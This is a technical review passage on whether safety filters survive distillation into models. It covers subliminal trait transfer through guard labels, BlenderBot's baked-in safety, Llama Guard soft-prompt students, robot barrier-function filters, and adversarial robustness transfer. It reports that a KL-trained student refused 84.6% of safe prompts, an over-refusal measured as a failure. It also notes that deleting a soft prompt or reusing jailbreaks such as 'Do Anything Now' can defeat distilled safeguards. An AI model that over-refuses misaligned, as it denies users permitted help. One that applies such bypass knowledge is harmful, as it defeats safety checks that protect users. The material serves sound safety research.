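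### Do guards and chat models share starting weights?

Hidden traits have a narrower route from a guard to a chat model, because a guard usually writes nothing for the student to copy.

A trait can still pass through labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge built on the same model and told to love a certain animal chose which lists to prefer. Training on those choices shifted the student toward the animal, and reversing the labels shifted it away. However, the researchers ranked each list by how much more likely the instruction made it, which isolates the trait in a way that an ordinary guard's labels would not.

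Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score as a reward, which is closer to training against a guard. They detected transfer in 17 of 46 valid experiments when judge and student came from the same model. The shifts were small, and the student's sampled answers changed in only two experiments. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 with judges from another model family, and none with larger judges from either family. But their judges scored texts for likelihood rather than safety, so a real guard might behave differently.

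Tang and Yen did find an effect across model families when a teacher only scored the student's own answers. Granite students avoided harm in 33% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 43% with the harm-avoiding one. But these teachers gave a probability for each token, which is much more information than a guard's single verdict on a whole response.

Guard models start out as general language models, so a guard and a chat model can share starting weights if the developer builds both from the same one, but often they don't. Alfarra and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama guard to train four students: a Qwen model, a Gemma model and two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama student could have shared the guard's starting weights, because the others differ from the guard in model family or size.

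For most pairs of guard and student, then, the student is likely to learn little from the guard beyond what the guard's verdicts on the training prompts show. If those prompts include no disguised requests, subliminal learning is unlikely to make up for their absence. A developer could encourage subliminal learning by building the guard from the chat model's starting weights, but the guard's mistakes could pass to the student in the same way.

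## What happened when filters were built into models and then removed?

Few teams have built a filter into a model, then removed the filter and tested the model without it. In the best-matched trials, the model kept roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the improvement the filter had brought. But one robot controller trained with a filter did worse without it than a controller with no safety training.

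### A chatbot that changes the subject

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, ran an early trial at Facebook AI Research. Their chatbot, BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained first on Reddit discussions, then on more polite conversations between paid crowdworkers. In the filtered version, a classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the system changed the subject to one of 1,087 topics, chosen at random.

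The team wanted to do without the filter because a chatbot with a separate classifier is harder to share and needs more computing power, and because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier out.

To "bake in" the filter, Xu and colleagues ran the classifier over the chatbot's training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the chatbot as usual. Deleting those examples would have been simpler, but a chatbot trained without examples of abuse wouldn't have learned how to answer it, and might have repeated it because these chatbots often copied their input.

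The main test used dialogues in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke six versions of the chatbot into saying something offensive. The team took 30 dialogues with each version, had every system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply.

| System | Acceptable replies | Replies most people would find unsafe | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.0% | 12.2% | – |
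| Standard classifier, kept | 87.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Standard classifier, baked in | 75.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Classifier with extra machine-labeled data, kept | 83.9% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Classifier with extra machine-labeled data, baked in | 78.3% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Baked in from the start of training | 68.3% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial dialogues, kept | 94.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

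The standard classifier raised the share of acceptable replies by 32.2 points when it stayed in place. Building it into the model raised the share by 20.6 points, about 64% as much. For the second classifier, the figure is 81%. With only 180 dialogues, the second classifier's gap between the two methods is ten replies and could be chance. The standard classifier's gap is 21 replies, which is less likely to be chance.

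Building the filters into models worked less well on the worst replies. The unprotected chatbot gave 22 replies that most people would find unsafe. Each of the two filters cut this to 6, but the models trained on their labels still gave 14 and 17. The same models cut milder offenses by 49% and 63%. These counts are small, but they suggest that the average score makes the trained models look safer than they are.

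The classifier trained on adversarial dialogues scored highest, at 94.4%, and adding another that detects sensitive topics raised the score to 96.6%. Nobody built either filter into a model, so the trial can't show whether a stronger filter would produce a safer model. The 94.4% may be too high, because none of the test dialogues came from attacks on that classifier, while a third came from attacks on the other two filters and another third from attacks on the models trained with those filters' labels.

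Part of the gap between filter and student may come from the training data. The classifier checked the chatbot's own drafts at deployment, but during baking in it checked replies written by people, mostly on Reddit. The student therefore learned when a person's reply would be offensive, which is only a rough guide to when its own would be.

### When the chatbot changed the subject needlessly

In ordinary conversation, the baked-in models almost never changed the subject without cause. The model taught by the standard classifier did so less often than the filtered system it was meant to imitate, which did so 2.6% of the time. When people compared conversations, they showed no significant preference between the unprotected chatbot and any of the three baked-in models trained to change the subject.

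On Reddit discussions, the same models changed the subject 66%, 53% and 97% of the time. Many of those discussions were offensive, so some of the changes were appropriate. But the classifier the team used to clean its Reddit training data removed only about 30% of the examples. If the test discussions were similar, the models also changed the subject in many harmless ones.

The model with the 97% rate was trained on baked-in examples from the start. An automatic classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies to Reddit discussions, but the model scored lowest of the three in the adversarial test, where people judged the replies. It may have learned to recognize Reddit's style instead of offensive content. The adversarial dialogues were chats between a person and a bot, so they looked more like the polite conversations in which it had learned to answer normally. Xu and colleagues didn't test this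 explanation.

Later training can undo safety built into a model. In one experiment with a smaller model of 400 million parameters, building in safety reduced flagged replies on Reddit discussions to 0.05%, compared with 15.9% for a model without protection. Fine-tuning the safe model on ordinary polite conversations raised the rate to 13.2%. When many change-of-subject examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data, the rate was 0.2%. A separate filter would have kept working in both cases, because fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change the filter.

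The proportion of such examples works somewhat like a filter's threshold. At the lowest proportion the team tried, the large model changed the subject in 0.2% of Reddit discussions, and the automatic classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. At the highest, the model changed the subject in 66% of discussions, and the classifier flagged 0.9% of its replies. But each new proportion required another training run, which changing a filter's threshold does not.

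### Better replies, graded by the filter

Three years later, many of the same researchers tried again with data from the public. BlenderBot 3 had been talking to users on an open website, and about 30% of them had been hostile or tried to trick it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used a new safety classifier to find unsafe replies in those conversations, then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to give a safe reply instead.

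| Training | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Feedback on good and bad replies | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Feedback, plus one fixed safe reply | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Feedback, plus varied safe replies | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Feedback, plus varied safe replies and examples of when not to use them | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

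When trained on a single fixed reply, the model gave it far too often, and its quality score fell by more than half. Xu and colleagues then varied the reply and included a word from the user's message so that the model could connect the warning to a topic. They also trained the model to make the canned reply less likely in safe conversations. Together, these changes restored the quality score. Qwen's model had the same problem when trained on a guard's score alone, and a penalty for refusals helped.

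Two simpler approaches failed. General feedback included safety as one of several things that made a reply good, but it didn't make the model safer in hostile conversations. Training the model to avoid known unsafe replies, without showing it what to say instead, left safety in the most hostile conversations at 64.8% and often made the model incoherent.

The near-perfect 99.6% result came from the same classifier that had picked out the unsafe training examples, so the grading would have missed any blind spot the model inherited from that classifier. Xu and colleagues had warned about a version of this problem in the 2020 paper. A filtered system appears perfect if its own filter does the grading, so they used human judges to compare filtered systems. The 2023 comparison of baked-in models used no human judges and included no filtered system.

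Meta kept a safety classifier running on the public chatbot. Xu and colleagues describe the classifier as a way to catch problems that the model misses.

### A guard model reduced to 100 vectors

Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm tested the idea with a modern guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B. The teacher was a chat model filtered by the guard, and the student was the same chat model with a soft prompt of 100 learned vectors instead of the guard.

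For each training prompt x, the guard scores the base model's draft y, and training adjusts the soft prompt to raise the average of

p(s=1|x, y) × min(0, log[q(y|x) / p(s=1|x, y)]) + p(s=0|x, y) × min(0, log[q(refusal|x) / p(s=0|x, y)])

where q is the student's probability and, as before, s = 1 stands for safe. The first term rewards the student for repeating the draft and the second for refusing. Each reward stops growing at a limit. If the guard gives a draft a 30% chance of being unsafe, the student gains nothing on that draft by refusing more than 30% of the time. The team derived this loss from the total variation distance. They also tried a loss based on KL divergence, which has no such limit.

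The researchers trained each soft prompt in a single pass over 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions about harmful and harmless subjects. Longer training made the students overfit without making them safer. The training prompts included no jailbreaks. The main test was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and a larger guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

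The filter raised the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 71% to 99%. Distillation raised the safety scores of a Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 20%. For the smaller Llama, the student trained with the KL loss was almost as safe as the filtered system, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 20%. The student trained with the total variation loss kept more of its accuracy but was less safe. No student was both as safe as the filtered system and as useful as the base model, and Alfarra and colleagues conclude that the field needs stronger distillation methods.

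The training prompts also mattered. The students improved less when the team used 5,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. The guard was the same in both cases, so a good filter doesn't guarantee a good student if the training prompts produce too few examples of what the filter can detect.

### What the soft prompts cost

| Measure | Base model | Filtered system | Total variation student | KL student |
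|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of safe BeaverTails prompts | 27.3% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 84.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68.9% | – | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.5% | – | 48.5% | 45.1% |

The total variation student refused safe prompts almost exactly as often as the filtered system, but the prompts came from the same collection as the training data. Similar refusal rates also don't show that the student and the system refused the same prompts.

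The KL student refused most of the safe prompts but followed the ordinary instructions in IFEval nearly as well as the base model. It apparently learned to refuse questions like those in BeaverTails, much as one of the 2020 chatbots may have learned to change the subject on anything resembling Reddit. The lack of a limit on the reward for refusing could be the cause. If so, the problem must come from drafts the guard was unsure about, because the two losses are the same when the guard is certain.

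The total variation student lost 3.5 points on IFEval and 4.0 on GSM8K, or 4.9 and 2.6 points under a second scoring rule for each test. These losses come from distillation, and a filter would mostly avoid them. A guard should rarely block the answer to a school mathematics problem, so the filtered system should score about as well as the base model.

### Soft prompts against other methods

Alfarra and colleagues also used their loss to train low-rank adapters and steering vectors. Soft prompts gave the largest safety gains at all seven learning rates tested, sometimes beating adapters by more than 20%. Steering vectors made the 1-billion-parameter Llama slightly safer but made the larger one less safe.

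This comparison somewhat favors soft prompts. To keep the number of learned values equal, the team limited the adapters to a very small rank of 2 or 3, and larger adapters might have done better. A single steering vector has far fewer values to learn than 100 prompt vectors. Capacity matters, since soft prompts became more effective as the team increased their number from 10 to 200.

Using the guard's score directly as a reward worked less well than imitation. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, left IFEval and GSM8K scores slightly above the base model's but hardly improved safety on HarmBench. PPO, a more elaborate method, raised the smaller Llama's score to 75%, only 4 points above the plain model's 71%. The gain is larger when measured from 49.75%, but that was the score with an untrained, random soft prompt, which had itself made the model less safe.

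### Who judged the answers, and who attacked

Llama Guard models served as both teacher and main judge, so a high score partly reflects agreement within one family of guards. Alfarra and colleagues checked their results with a guard from another company, IBM's Granite Guardian 8B. It rated 92.25% of the plain 1-billion-parameter Llama's responses on HarmBench safe, whereas Llama Guard 3 8B had rated 71% safe. On 400 prompts, Granite Guardian found 31 unsafe responses and Llama Guard found about 116.

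The two judges differ by about 21 points, which is as large as the improvement that distillation is supposed to bring. Both still rated the students as safer. By Granite Guardian's ratings, unsafe responses fell from 31 to 7 for the smaller Llama and from 17 to 6 for the larger one. The researchers didn't report Granite Guardian's score for the filtered system, so the only measurement of the gap between student and teacher comes from the judge related to the teacher.

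The results on jailbreaks were mixed. On 500 jailbreak prompts from public collections, distillation improved the safety scores of both Llama models by more than 5%. On a well-known jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", the larger Llama's score rose from 37% to 77%. That is a big improvement for a student trained without jailbreak prompts, but nearly a quarter of its responses were still unsafe. Without a score for the filtered system on the same attack, we can't tell whether the student failed to learn some of the guard's resistance or the guard would have missed those responses too.

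Alfarra and colleagues report no attack designed against the distilled model, but they expect that a strong attacker with full access to its weights could break it, especially by targeting the soft prompt. This matters for their intended use because a phone's owner may be able to extract the weights. The owner could also restore the original model by deleting the soft prompt, so a soft prompt is no harder to remove than a filter. The training of the 2020 chatbots, by contrast, was spread across all their weights.

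They also argue that distillation has security advantages, because it leaves an attacker one component to target instead of two and no unfiltered draft to intercept. The first advantage is doubtful, since an attacker who needs a harmful answer must get past both components of a filtered system but only one distilled model.

### A robot that learns from its filter

Robotics allows a cleaner test because engineers can define a filter mathematically and check for collisions without using another model. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained robots with such a filter and then ran them without it.

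Their filter is a control barrier function, which is a formula h that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. In the simplest case, h is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle. The filter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The robot may therefore approach an obstacle only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If α is 2 per second, the limit is 2 meters per second at a distance of 1 meter and 0.2 meters per second at 10 centimeters. When the controller proposes a velocity that breaks this rule, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

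Yang and colleagues combined two ways of using the filter in reinforcement learning. They let it correct the robot's movements during training, and they also added a penalty to the reward:

min(0, rate of change of h + α × h) + exp(−d²/σ²) − 1

Here d is the difference between the velocity the controller proposed and the corrected one, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. Both parts are zero when the filter has nothing to correct. So the controller loses reward for needing a correction, even though the correction prevented a collision.

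The team tested each part in a simple simulation where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The success rates come from 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

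The controller trained with the filter alone came to rely on it. It succeeded almost every time with the filter running, but without the filter it succeeded less often than a controller trained with no protection.

The penalty accounted for nearly all the safety that remained without the filter. Adding the filter to training with the penalty raised success without a filter from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter may have helped more when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The controller trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which would be useful for a robot learning in the real world.

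When the team removed its filter, even the best controller's failures rose from about 10 in 1,000 to 73 in 1,000. Yang and colleagues prove that their filter, designed for continuous motion, also keeps the robot close to safe in a simulation that moves in small steps. Shorter steps reduce the possible error. But the proof applies to the filter, and the only evidence that the controller stays safe without it comes from tests.

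Some of those tests used a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. With no filter running, it steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimeters high, while a controller trained without the method stumbled on them. However, these were demonstrations without success rates or a comparison with a filtered robot.

### Why a controller can come to depend on its filter

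*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce performance in the long run, even if the controller has no information about the filter. This seems at first to contradict the 38.7% figure.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could eventually lead to failure and no others. It also assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, the rules of its environment don't change, and the rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, the best long-run reward possible with the filter equals the best that any completely safe controller could earn without it. A completely safe controller earns the same reward with the filter, because the filter never changes its actions. No filtered controller can earn more than the best safe one, because the filter lets only safe actions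 through. A learning algorithm that comes close to the best filtered result is therefore equally close to the best safe one.

But the theorem applies to the controller and filter together, and Oh and colleagues state that the same filter must run at deployment. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall and the filter changes "go straight" to "turn left". With the filter on, a controller that proposes turning left and one that proposes going straight will make the same movements and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor either, and both are optimal under the theorem. If an engineer then removes the filter, the controller that proposes going straight will hit the wall.

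This explains how the filter-only controller could score 98.8% with its filter and 38.7% without it. The penalty breaks the tie by counting against the unsafe action as soon as the controller proposes it.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car with two kinds of filter. One simulated each action before allowing it, to check that the car could still stop safely afterward. It prevented every violation in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of danger and let some violations through, though fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. With either filter, the car performed at least as well as with those methods. The team always kept the filter in place. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also kept it in place in *Turning Safety into Competence*, which extended the theorem to contests between robots and found that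 a robot must train with its filter to compete well while using it.

A language model could develop the same dependence. If a developer runs a filter during reinforcement learning and rewards the model only for what the user sees, a harmful draft that the filter replaces with a good answer gets the same reward as a good draft. Training would then not push the model to stop writing harmful drafts. The chatbot trials avoided this problem by training the model to produce the safe reply itself.

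### How much protection survived

Three comparisons test the same filter first while it runs at deployment and then after it has been built into the model and removed. The results give two quite different impressions of how well internalized safety works.

| Comparison | Share of the filter's gain that survived | Failures with the filter | Failures after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, standard classifier | 64% | 12.8% | 24.4% |
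| BlenderBot, classifier with extra data | 81% | 16.1% | 21.7% |
| Simulated robot, filter and penalty | 87% | 1.0% | 7.3% |

The robot kept the largest share of its filter's benefit, but its failures also increased by the largest factor, about seven. Its filter had allowed so few failures that losing even a small part of the benefit multiplied them. A developer replacing a weak filter might accept the result in the second row, but replacing a filter that fails once in a hundred cases risks a much larger proportional increase in failures.

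All the successful methods trained the model on what it should have done when the filter intervened, or penalized it when the filter had to correct it. The language models in these trials had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn a filter's judgments more accurately. None of the distilled filters had withstood thousands of hours of attack, as Anthropic's classifiers had.

None of these teams gave attackers equal time against a filtered system and a model distilled from it. Xu and colleagues came closest in 2020, because 60 of their 180 test dialogues came from crowdworkers who were trying to provoke the baked-in models. But every system answered the same recorded dialogues, so nobody could look for new weaknesses in the finished models. The team also reported only the combined scores.

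The trials also measured totals instead of comparing decisions prompt by prompt, so they don't show how often a student and its filter disagreed, or whether a student was less certain when it was wrong. A developer who wants to remove a filter would need both facts to know which prompts the student is likely to get wrong.

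## Does resistance to adversarial inputs pass from teacher to student?

A student that copies a robust teacher only on ordinary inputs can lose nearly all of the teacher's resistance to attack, but it can keep most of it if its training also includes attacks made against the student. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, where researchers can state exactly how much an attacker may change an input and then run the same attack on teacher and student.

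### Measuring robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Pixels have brightness values from 0 to 255, and in the usual test the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, written 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack within that limit. The true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured one, because an attack can fail to find an alteration that would have worked.

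Most of the results below use two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change, and repeats, often 20 times. AutoAttack is stronger and combines several attacks, and a classifier gets credit for an image only if all of them fail.

Ordinary training provides almost no protection against adversarial inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network labeled 95% of unaltered images correctly, but none of the images altered by AutoAttack. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images, raised accuracy under attack to 48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 82.5%.

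### Two results that seem to conflict

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled an adversarially trained ResNet18 into a smaller network, MobileNetV2, using only unaltered images. The teacher's robust accuracy against PGD attacks was 44.5%, and the student's was 38.2%.

Two years later, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) reported in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. Their WideResNet teacher had a robust accuracy of 56.7%, while their smaller MobileNetV2 student had only 6.0%.

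In the first paper, some students also lost most of their teacher's robustness. Robust accuracy fell from 45.8% in one WideResNet teacher to 5.5% in its student, and from 56.6% to 21.7% with another teacher. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it fell from 28.4% to 1.3%, though that student also did badly on unaltered images.

The WideResNet with 56.6% is probably the one Shao and colleagues used, since both teams used the same training method and report the same accuracy on unaltered images, 84.92%. But Goldblum and colleagues trained their student only to match the teacher, while Shao and colleagues gave half the weight to the true labels. With the ResNet18 teacher, giving the true labels just 1% of the weight lowered the student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%, and giving them half lowered it to 2.7%. Meanwhile, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77% to 92%, far above the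 teacher's. The student had probably learned patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily disturb.

True labels can't be the whole explanation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used no true labels, and its student had the same architecture as its teacher. Under AutoAttack, the teacher's robust accuracy was 42.5% and the student's was 0.5%. Goldblum and colleagues tested their clean-image students with PGD, and AutoAttack might have given them lower scores. The networks and training settings also differed, and the three papers don't separate these causes.

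Training on unaltered images teaches a student what to output for those images, but not how quickly its output should change as an image changes. Two curves can pass through the same points with very different slopes, and an attacker looks for steep slopes. This is an extreme case of the problem with average distances, because attacked images almost never occur in the training data.

### Training the student on attacked images

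Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, adversarially robust distillation, minimizes the average of

α × t² × KL[T(x), S(x + δ)] + (1 − α) × CE[S(x), y]

Here x is an image, y is its true label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. T and S are the teacher's and student's outputs, t is the temperature, and CE is cross-entropy. The weight α sets the importance of matching the teacher relative to matching the true label.

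For each image, the developer runs ten steps of PGD against the current student to find δ, then trains the student to bring its output on the altered image closer to the teacher's output on the original. The method is slow because the attacks must be recomputed as the student changes. Training took 41 hours in one case, compared with 5 hours for distillation on unaltered images.

With this method, the MobileNetV2 student of the ResNet18 teacher reached 50.2%, higher than its teacher's 44.5%. The student of the more robust WideResNet reached 50.4%, up from 21.7%. Melis and colleagues used a similar method, and their student still classified 41.6% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, nearly as many as its teacher.

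However, most of this robustness comes from training on attacks, and the teacher adds only a little. Goldblum and colleagues adversarially trained a MobileNetV2 without a teacher, and it reached 46.9% robust accuracy. When they used their method, adversarially robust distillation, with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher that had zero robust accuracy, the student still reached 44.6%. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack and found that adversarially robust distillation beat standard adversarial training by 2.0 points for ResNet-18 and 3.6 for MobileNetV2.

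The attacks also have to target the student. When Goldblum and colleagues added adversarial examples made from the teacher to ordinary distillation, robust accuracy rose only from 38.2% to 38.3%. A file of jailbreaks that once worked on a filter is similar to those examples. A closer equivalent of adversarially robust distillation would be to search for new jailbreaks against the student throughout training and teach it the filtered system's response to each. None of the chatbot trials described earlier did this.

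### Matching how the teacher's output changes

Shao and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require finding attacks. Input-gradient alignment adds a third term to the usual distillation loss:

λ₁ × CE[S(x), y] + λ₂ × t² × KL[S(x), T(x)] + λ₃ × ‖∇CE[S(x), y] − ∇CE[T(x), y]‖

The symbol ∇ stands for the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. The double bars denote the distance between the student's gradient and the teacher's, and λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are weights. The student therefore learns the teacher's outputs and some information about their slopes.

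The table gives robust accuracies with and without each remedy. The perturbation limit is 8/255 except in the last row, where it is 0.003, less than one step of brightness.

| Teacher and student | Attack | Teacher | Student, unaltered images only | Student, attacked images | Student, gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% | – |
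| WideResNet to MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% | – |
| The same, with half the weight on true labels | PGD | 56.7% | 6.0% | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| WideResNet to MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% | – |
| Seven-layer network to the same design, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 42.5% | 0.5% | 41.6% | – |
| ResNet50 to ResNet18, ImageNet | PGD | 59.4% | 1.5% | Training failed | 37.5% |

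Combining the two remedies raised the third row's student to 27.5%. Gradient alignment also worked on a student that already had ordinary training, which is closer to the case of a chat model learning from a filter. It raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 24.6% to 50.4% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. But the benefit shrank under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.01, the ResNet18 student's robust accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 30.0% for its teacher.

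Shao and colleagues also offer a theorem about certified robustness, which means a proof that no alteration within a given limit changes the label. According to the theorem, a student keeps its teacher's certified limit, assuming that the student has zero loss on every image in the data and that both networks are linear within the limit, meaning their outputs change at a constant rate. Two such networks with the same output at an image and the same rates of change must agree everywhere within the limit. If the teacher's label never changes there, the student's can't either.

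Real students don't meet these conditions. At 8/255, the gradient-aligned student's loss departed from a straight line by about 4.9, enough to lower the probability of the right label from nearly 100% to under 1%. The proof also has a gap, because a loss of zero requires complete certainty about the true label, which makes the gradient of the loss zero whatever the slopes are. Matching that gradient therefore gives no information about the slopes. With more than two categories, matching this one gradient also doesn't determine the slope of every category's score. The theorem helps explain why gradient alignment works, but a developer can't use it as a safety guarantee.

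Melis and colleagues obtained real certificates by adding a different term to distillation on attacked images. The term calculates, layer by layer, a range wide enough to contain every output that an allowed alteration could produce, and it penalizes ranges that include a wrong label. With alterations limited to 2/255, a verification program proved the student robust on 65.1% of test images, but within the time limit it couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten. The student was 79.2% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 88.7% for the teacher. Since the teacher had no certificates to pass on, the student's came from the added term. Such proofs need a mathematical limit on what the attacker can change, which is hard to set for jailbreaks because they can be almost any text.

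### A robust BERT teacher

Robustness transferred very poorly in a test with text. In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with others of similar meaning, reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 12.4%. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 21.3%.

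The researchers then distilled each version of BERT into a student with 6.4 million parameters. Under attack, the ordinary teacher's student scored 7.1% and the adversarially trained teacher's student scored 7.3%. Adding the adversarial examples from the teacher's training raised these scores to 7.6% and 7.9%.

This is weak evidence against adversarially robust distillation for text, because Guo and colleagues didn't generate fresh attacks against the student during distillation. The teacher also wasn't very robust itself, and the student was far smaller. When they trained the student directly on adversarial examples after distillation, its accuracy under attack reached 22.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.0% to 73.4%. Searching for a student architecture that resists attack worked much better. The best one scored 45.8% under attack and 84.1% on unaltered reviews, even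 though its teacher was the ordinary BERT.

### Defensive distillation

A high robustness score can also mean that the attack failed for a superficial reason. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed distillation as a defense. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design on the first network's soft targets at that temperature, and runs the second network at the normal temperature of 1. On one network, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defense also stopped a second existing attack.

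*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke the defense that same month. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by temperature. When the temperature is then set to 1, the network assigns almost all the probability to one answer for every input. The gradients attackers use to alter inputs nearly vanish, and the original attack also goes wrong because it weights all changes in the raw scores equally.

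Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before calculating the gradients and made two other small changes. On handwritten digits, the attack's success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network, so the defense provided no real protection.

In a follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. They also showed that adversarial examples made against an undefended network fooled the distilled one, a method that requires no gradients from the distilled network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defense and proposes a revised version.

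Defensive distillation had passed tests that used attacks written for undefended networks. A distilled chat model that resists recorded jailbreaks has passed a similar test. Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails before trusting a defense, and checking whether attacks on the undefended model also work on the defended one. To check this for a distilled filter, researchers would develop jailbreaks on the original chat model without its filter and then try them on the student.

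### The best recent students

In 2026, the strongest small students in these studies classified 52% to 53% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 52.5%, close to its teacher's 54.3%. Their method also gives the student the teacher's output on a second altered version of each image, which leaves the teacher at least as confident in the true label as the original does.

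More robust teachers often produce less robust students. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students with several public teachers. A teacher with 56.9% robust accuracy produced a student with 52.2%, while a teacher with 73.7% produced a student with 44.1%, below the 46.5% from adversarial training without a teacher.

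Lee and Chung found that the stronger teacher was very confident even on images altered to fool the student. Its soft targets were therefore close to plain labels, and the student kept improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. For 98% of training images, an attack on the student affected the weaker teacher much as a direct attack on that teacher would, compared with 20% for the stronger teacher. When Lee and Chung gave more weight to images on which the teacher was uncertain, the stronger teacher's student improved to 50.3%.

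A later paper by the same researchers, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), proposes a cause. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods, all of which misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, a teacher that is confident about such images makes the student memorize random details of them, which leaves it easier to attack. A teacher that is uncertain about them doesn't have this effect. In experiments with five distillation methods, students' accuracy under attack averaged 40.7% with a confident teacher and 50.6% with an uncertain one. The best student reached 52.7%.

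These experiments involved only images. If the results also hold for text, a guard model that gives confident labels to requests whose harm the student can't detect could make the student less robust. This is a concern because guard models tend to be overconfident.

Even the better students are much weaker against attacks that differ from those in training. One student model from Lee and Chung (2025) scored 50.4% under AutoAttack but 27.2% on a test with six unfamiliar kinds of attack, some of which allowed larger changes to the input.

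### Shared weaknesses

An input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task, probably because both have learned to rely on similar patterns. A student may share even more of its teacher's weaknesses because it has learned to draw the line between categories where the teacher does.

Guo and colleagues tested two students trained from BERT on movie reviews altered to fool BERT. The students got 46% and 44% of these reviews wrong, compared with about 10% of unaltered reviews. Reviews altered to fool one student fooled the other 39% to 44% of the time, so attacking the teacher was only slightly more effective than attacking the other student. Because both students learned from BERT, the experiment can't show how much of the shared weakness came from the teacher and how much from the task.

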